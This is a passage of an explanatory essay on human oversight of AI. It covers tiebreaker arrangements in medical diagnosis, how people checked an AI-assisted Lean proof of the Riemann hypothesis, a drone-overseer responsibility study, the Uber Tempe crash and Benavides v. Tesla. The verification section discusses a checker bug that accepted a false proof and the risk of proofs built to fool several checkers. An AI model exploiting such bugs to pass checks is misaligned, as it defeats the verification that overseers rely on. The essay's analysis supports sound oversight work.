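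Less contact with the AI can even produce better decisions. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared several arrangements in four medical studies. The least interactive one that still used both was the same kind of tiebreaker procedure as in *Beyond AI advice*, with a second doctor, who had not seen either answer, deciding whenever the first doctor and the AI disagreed. The accuracy of each arrangement was as follows:

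| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart tracing (ECG) | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's advice with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Involving the second doctor gave the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although its lead on spine X-rays was not significant. On heart tracings, it was less accurate than the AI alone and far less accurate than direct advice.

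A short calculation explains most of this. Let H be the accuracy of a doctor and A that of the AI, and assume that they and the second doctor make their mistakes independently. The final decision is right if the first doctor and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second doctor is right. With two possible answers, the expected accuracy is

HA + H[H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A].

For the knee scans this gives 87%, and for the heart tracings 64%, both close to the results. The doctors reading heart tracings were right only 54% of the time, so using one of them to settle a disagreement was little better than chance. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a weak tiebreaker also makes direct advice easier to justify, because people need only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad to do better than the tiebreaker.

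Cabitza and colleagues simulated this arrangement from answers that the participants had already given independently, and doctors who know they are settling a dispute might behave differently. They also compared two doctors and an AI with one doctor and an AI, so some of the benefit may come from the extra doctor. On the knee scans, the first doctor and the AI disagreed about a third of the time, and each disagreement would require another reading.

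The results still suggest that more interaction isn't always better. Conversation can reveal why two parties disagree, but it also lets them influence each other, as happened when the AI copied the doctors' diagnoses. Cabitza and colleagues mention, but have not yet tested, a variant in which the two doctors judge the case separately and then discuss it, which might keep the advantages of both conversation and separate judgment.

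## A proof too long to read, checked by computer

A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis has to rely largely on her own medical knowledge. Mathematicians can sometimes verify a proof without relying on their own knowledge of the subject, because a computer can check every step. In November 2026, they used this kind of check to establish that a proof written with AI was correct before anyone fully understood it.

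The proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If this is true, the standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number has only a small error.

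### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the problem with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and he steered the work to a full-scale problem resembling it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

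The argument adapts a method that Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes of length X, which Alpöge says is the idea that would most astonish other mathematicians.

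An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, outlines the rest. The theta lifts help produce an upper bound on certain sums over primes. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would exceed the bound. A symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½.

Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and no comments. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all. Early accounts also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge has since called a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).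 He also admitted that the code was full of junk but pointed out that it compiles. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic colleagues and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines.

### What the computer checks and what people check

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics with nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

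Take a toy theorem: the square of every odd number is odd. We first have to define "odd". A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, where n and k are whole numbers of zero or more. To prove the theorem, we write n as 2k + 1 and multiply out:

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

This has the required form, with 2k² + 2k in place of k. The kernel checks the substitution and the algebra. Even if the proof were a million lines long, a reader could skip it, because anything the kernel correctly accepts follows from the axioms.

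The reader cannot skip the definition. Suppose someone forgets the 2 and defines n as odd if n = k + 1. Every positive whole number would then be "odd", and the theorem would mean only that the square of a positive number is positive. The kernel would accept a proof of this, because it is true.

The reader also has to check that the proof makes no extra assumptions. An author could add "every square is odd" as an axiom, or use Lean's placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing, and the theorem would follow at once. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both tricks.

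The same division of labour applies to the Riemann hypothesis. An interactive map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1). The first exception removes the one point where the zeta function has no ordinary value. The second covers exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on, because Lean counts n from zero.

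*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) also reported on the statement 16 months before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to what Claude could prove.

### The checks in November

The day after the release, the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, had posted eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

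- *Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?* Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

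This certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked Alpöge's proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file when he rechecked them, and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the theorems depend on. By 26 November, he had confirmed that the 76,000-line version proves the same five statements, and six kernels had accepted it.

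### What can still go wrong

Claude also helped check its own work, but the verdict doesn't depend on trusting it. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers behind the communities' certificate. However, con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that the official kernel checked this proof and that a developer, Joachim Breitner, supervised the work closely. Nanoda is a separate program by Chris Bailey, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests.

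Checkers can have bugs, though. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a rule that halves even numbers and roughly triples odd ones. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), a week-old version of the checker nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. The Lean team had a fix for the kernel an hour after the report.

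Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical of independent proof checkers. Its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then breaks down too. This is a fair objection to relying on two checkers, particularly if someone can search for a proof that fools both. But more than half a dozen current programs would have to fail on the Riemann proof for it to be wrong, including two that have themselves been proved sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

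A wrong formal statement is a more persistent problem. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean version accidentally allows zeros, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone trying to prove it should discover the mistake. The faulty definition of "odd" is more dangerous because it produces a true theorem about something else.

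This kind of mistake is also harder to spot when the statement is long. The formal Riemann hypothesis fits on one line because Mathlib already contained the definitions it needs. Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 additional lines. The statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When he wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully.

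People can also misjudge what a formal proof covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

A written proof may be wrong even when its theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not match the accompanying written proof. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem but is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

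### Collaboration or delegation?

Alpöge and Claude clearly collaborated on choosing the approach. Alpöge supplied the initial direction and adjusted it as results came in. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months rather than just asking Claude to solve the problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus also says that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That is harder to establish, since one success with a human guide doesn't show what would have happened without one.

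Alpöge delegated more of the work to Claude as they completed the argument, and he acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of it. He could still redirect Claude or stop, but he could not reliably have found a mistake in those parts by reading them. He could judge the work by whether Lean accepted the result.

In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had improved a known result about the zeros of the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. By November, the Lean check came first, before people had done most of the reading.

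Mathematicians used software to check the steps of the proof, but decided for themselves what the theorem should say. They were not collaborating with Claude at this stage, because nobody needed its opinion on whether the proof was correct. They could still evaluate the result, and could have rejected it if a check had failed.

People are again working closely with AI, this time to understand the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, proves none of them outright, and lists what remains to be written. Lean's check of the original code does not cover the guide, so readers must either follow its argument themselves or check it against the code.

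### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Long multiplication shows that 1,001 × 999 = 999,999. The identity (n + 1)(n − 1) = n² − 1 explains why, and you can also use it to find that 10,001 × 9,999 = 99,999,999 without doing another long multiplication. Mathematicians want proofs to explain results in this way because they can use the explanation on other problems.

The first kind is still valuable. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now remove that assumption without understanding any of Alpöge's code. But they cannot yet tell which of its ideas would work elsewhere, or whether most of it is necessary.

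Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he argues that a proof once had to come with its author's understanding but no longer does, and he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an enormous library and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read. He later accepted a reader's criticism that this comparison understated Alpöge's role, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

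Persiflage has the better argument about publication, since withholding a correct proof would not have helped anyone understand it. He also tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, and concludes that work on the hypothesis can now begin. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist cited by Torres, also expected the proof to stand but thought it would take years to extract its ideas. A reader of Persiflage pointed out that mathematicians had already accepted the classification of finite simple groups even though, in the reader's view, nobody understands the whole proof.

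### Where else an independent check can help

People who have an independent way to check an AI's results can hold it to account without matching its abilities, trusting it or following its reasoning. In the notation of the benefits office example, a good proof checker rejects almost every wrong output (h is close to 1) and almost no right ones (f is close to 0), so it is useful however accurate the AI is.

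False alarms also do little harm, because a rejected proof leaves the question open. Sutherland got no verdict on the Riemann proof from two older checkers because they did not support one of the proof's features. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

Software sometimes comes close to this. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts a list of numbers. Running it on 20 lists shows only that it works on those lists. To cover every list, we need a proof that the output is always in increasing order and contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Con-leche shows that developers can hold a substantial AI-written program to a formal specification, although de Moura warns that bugs in the compiler could still affect it. Most programs have no complete specification, and de Moura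 (2025) notes that people often rely on manual review or partial testing instead.

In medicine, the check often comes too late to protect the patient, and, as with heart sounds, nobody may follow up a "normal" result. A hospital can use the outcomes it does learn about to estimate how often a system is wrong, but a doctor can rarely use them to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. By contrast, mathematicians could wait another day for a computer to finish checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

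An independent check helps least with judgment calls like those in the Greenfields analysis, where a computer could verify every calculation but could not decide which measure of productivity to use.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, AI may improve fastest where people can check its work, and its successes there will be weak evidence about its reliability elsewhere.

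A single job can include both kinds of task. In the benefits office, a second program could check whether the software applied the income limit correctly, and the clerk could rely on that check without understanding how the software works. No such program could settle whether an applicant is in too much pain to work. To rely on the software for that judgment, the clerk would need evidence she could assess herself, or the kind of track record and recourse that make it reasonable to trust a specialist.

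## Drone overseers and drivers who could not step in

Someone supervising a drone or a car may have only seconds to notice a problem and act. Designers can help by removing dangerous options from the screen, but people with fewer options may feel less responsible for what happens. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone.

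### Ten flights and at least one crash

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound signaled a critical situation, such as bad weather. The video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest.

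On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted every participant to experience at least one. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they, the AI system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

People with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, as expected, since they had little chance of making a mistake. They also felt less responsible for the crash. A second option was enough to restore the sense of responsibility, since people with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, or in speed or accuracy. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people with all six could probably rule those out themselves.

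The paper contradicts itself about how responsible people held the AI. The abstract reports that judgments of the AI did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant effect (p < 0.01), with a difference between people who had one option and people who had six. That section does not state which group held the AI more responsible. Only the ratings of the developer showed no significant difference.

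Participants' reported feelings are also a poor guide to their actual responsibility. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, yet people with six options felt more responsible than people with one. They may have been thinking of earlier flights, because the questionnaire asked about "the crash of the drone" without specifying which one. People with several options could have crashed the drone before through their own mistakes, while those with one option rarely could. Part of the difference may therefore reflect an accurate memory of past errors, and the study cannot show how much.

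### Choices that change nothing

Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but this was not a real choice because a drone in trouble needed some response. Participants seem to have understood this, since they rejected everything in only about 2% of decisions.

Someone with one selectable action and a "reject" button formally has two options. An employer could truthfully report that a human approved every manoeuvre, even though in practice the AI chose them. The number of buttons does not show whether a person has a real choice. On the tenth flight, even participants with six selectable actions had only pseudo-choices, and they could not have known that until the drone crashed.

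If a second button is enough to make people feel responsible, a company might be tempted to add a useless one so that the overseer is more willing to accept the blame. Faas and colleagues warn against this, and agree with Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act.

The researchers also ask whether the law should require a human overseer when restricting the choices improves safety and the human adds little. On the first nine flights, the human with one option could only do harm, by rejecting an action that would have worked. But the researchers had guaranteed that the AI would be right on those flights, and real delivery drone operators have no such guarantee. When the simulated AI failed on the tenth flight, the person watching could not help.

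### Feeling responsible, being responsible and being liable

Feeling responsible is a state of mind that a questionnaire can measure. Being responsible is a moral matter, and on most accounts people deserve blame for a harm only if they contributed to it and knew enough, or should have known enough, to avoid it. Being legally liable means that a court can punish someone or make them pay.

Feeling responsible, being to blame and being legally liable often do not coincide. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something no bystander does, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he is not to blame. A manufacturer may have to compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody there was careless. A company can also behave badly and never face a charge.

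In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that they lose that ability if the machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, and it becomes unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning in 2007 to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

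In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, which can extend to artificial systems as well as to the people around them. For example, we can demand an explanation or correct the behaviour. Tigard is right that people can respond to a harmful machine in many ways, but retraining a program does not give a victim's family someone to answer for the death.

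A stronger objection to Matthias's argument is that developers who release a machine they know to be unpredictable have chosen to risk other people's safety. Matthias could answer that this makes them responsible for taking that risk but not for the particular death. The size of the remaining responsibility gap would then depend on how much the developers knew about the danger.

### The ironies of automation

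Companies often deal with an unreliable machine by having someone watch it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this goes wrong in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which drew on studies of industrial plant operators. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

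A person overseeing a machine usually has to monitor it and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. By the time the machine fails, the operator may be out of practice and may not know what state the process is in. The task is also harder than the one the operator used to do every day, because something has already gone wrong.

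Bainbridge therefore concluded that automation can require more training for operators, although companies often expect it to require less.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise.

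The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down at the centre console |
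| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
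| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took over, at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

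Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within the system's braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

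The car travelled about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds, so an operator who relied on the alert had only a pseudo-choice by the time it sounded. Watching the road would have given the operator a real choice. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the journey, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events, but the tablet's records showed she had not.

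### What investigators found at Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, especially when it rarely fails. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

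Uber had several chances to protect pedestrians from an operator's lapse. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system on, varying how Herzberg walked in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test on a closed track, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

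Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet to make recording easier. A second person could have noticed a hazard, and would have noticed if the operator was watching a television show.

Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier.

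These findings leave little room for a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but people at Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard, since the company trained its operators to look out for them and the operators routinely met them. People at Uber also decided how the software should predict pedestrians' movements, when the car should brake, and how many people should watch the road. Uber later changed these decisions. In its own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

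In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber criminally. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company and its operator. A jury could not have used the NTSB's report anyway, because federal law bars these reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

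### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's 2019 paper applied the idea to cases such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

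Vasquez does not fit the definition well, because she could steer, brake or switch the system off, and nothing blocked her view. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had the causal power to prevent the crash and could have gained the knowledge she needed by looking up. Video shows her taking out the phone and placing it in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive.

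Vasquez still bears some responsibility because she could have left the phone in her bag, but the job itself arguably produced the distraction. The NTSB calls prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and observes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had repeated the same loop for months with little to do, and at least 18 colleagues had broken the same rule. These facts make her conduct easier to understand and give Uber a larger share of the responsibility.

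An operator who had no phone and had watched the road carefully for half an hour would have been a clearer example. Suppose her mind had wandered for five seconds as Herzberg stepped into the lane. The car would have behaved the same way. If prosecutors had then charged only her, she would have taken the blame for a lapse that any employer should expect from a normal person.

An employer can foresee such lapses without knowing who will have them. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose that the software dangerously misread a pedestrian once in every 5,000 trips, and that a conscientious operator missed one hazard in ten. Those 50,000 trips would produce, on average, ten dangerous errors and one collision. The two rates are invented, but a company that tests cars on public roads should estimate the real ones and add safeguards if the expected number of collisions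 is too high.

The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits Vasquez herself. She deserved blame, but blaming her can still shield the company from scrutiny. Hers was the only conviction, and a television show on a phone is a much simpler story than a braking delay, a disabled safety system and a missing colleague.

### A driver, a manufacturer and a jury

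A criminal court decides whether each defendant committed an offence, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as a Miami jury did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could steer within a lane and keep a set speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster than the system allowed, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

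The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists what the car had detected: the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet. The car did not brake or give an audible warning of any of them. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot shut off with another visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, which left about 150 feet at 62 mph. The alert was of little use to McGee because he was reaching for the floor.

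McGee took responsibility at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." Tesla relied heavily on this admission. In a statement to NPR (2025), it blamed a distracted driver and maintained that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. But a driver's admission shows only that he was at fault and doesn't rule out that others were too.

The injured parties argued that the car was defective because Tesla had not prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, had not used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and had not designed the car to brake for hazards outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) summarises these arguments and then disputes them.

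Tesla already had evidence that McGee was misusing the system. In the three months he owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He could easily evade these "strikeouts" by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his access.

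### Selling a system that needs watching

The case also depended on what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Its owner's manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. But a company commercial included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." This comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, though Tesla used it as a selling point. In a 2017 talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

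No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's prediction, which weakens the link between this publicity and the crash. He had probably watched videos online, though, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he knew the car could not drive itself and that reacting to stop signs was his job, but he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked car. A person can know that braking is his job and still expect the car to catch his mistakes, and someone who expects that will take more risks.

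The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies reply that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. Florida courts judge a product by the technology available when the company made it, and the three missing features were not standard. Some also carried risks, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

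That argument is stronger for the braking feature than for the restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla specified in its manual where drivers should use the steering feature, and the car could already tell highways from other roads, since it limited cruise control to 45 mph off highways. Tesla could probably have used the same information to switch off the steering feature on roads it wasn't meant for.

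It is harder to establish whether that would have saved Benavides Leon. The injured parties' own experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers reach for their phones in ordinary cars too. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to bend down to the floor at 62 mph, because the car may leave the road.

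### Dividing the fault and the damages

The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the injured parties.

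Tesla therefore received a third of the fault but about three quarters of the $329 million in total damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) calls this baseless because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the fault percentages only divide responsibility for one crash, while punitive damages concern how badly a company behaved, and Tesla had sold the same system to many other drivers. According to NPR, Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that jurors could reasonably conclude that Tesla had recklessly risked lives to develop its product and increase its profits. Someone could accept that reasoning and still think $200 million in punitive damages is too much.

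The verdict also depended on access to the car's data. Electrek reports that Tesla told the injured parties that certain crash data did not exist, that an independent researcher recovered it, and that the judge later sanctioned the company for deliberate violations. When a manufacturer holds the records, a driver's confession may be the only evidence that is easy to get.

Unlike Vasquez, McGee did not take the blame alone, but this does not show that Tesla behaved worse than Uber. Arizona prosecutors had to decide whether a crime had taken place, and Uber's settlement kept its conduct away from a jury. In Florida, Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*), and the jurors could assign part of the fault to the company without excusing the driver.

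In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and leave the jury's division of fault unchanged.

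## Insurance reviewers held to an algorithm's prediction

Some of the staff who reviewed nursing-home stays for the American insurer UnitedHealth looked closely at their patients and told the health news site STAT that some clearly still needed care. STAT reported that their employer measured them on how closely patients' stays matched an algorithm's prediction.

### From a prediction to a denial

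The patients were covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers provide under contract with the government. After a hospital stay, Medicare covers time in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation that can practically be provided only there. In July 2019, UnitedHealth began using naviHealth to review such stays, and it bought the company the following year.

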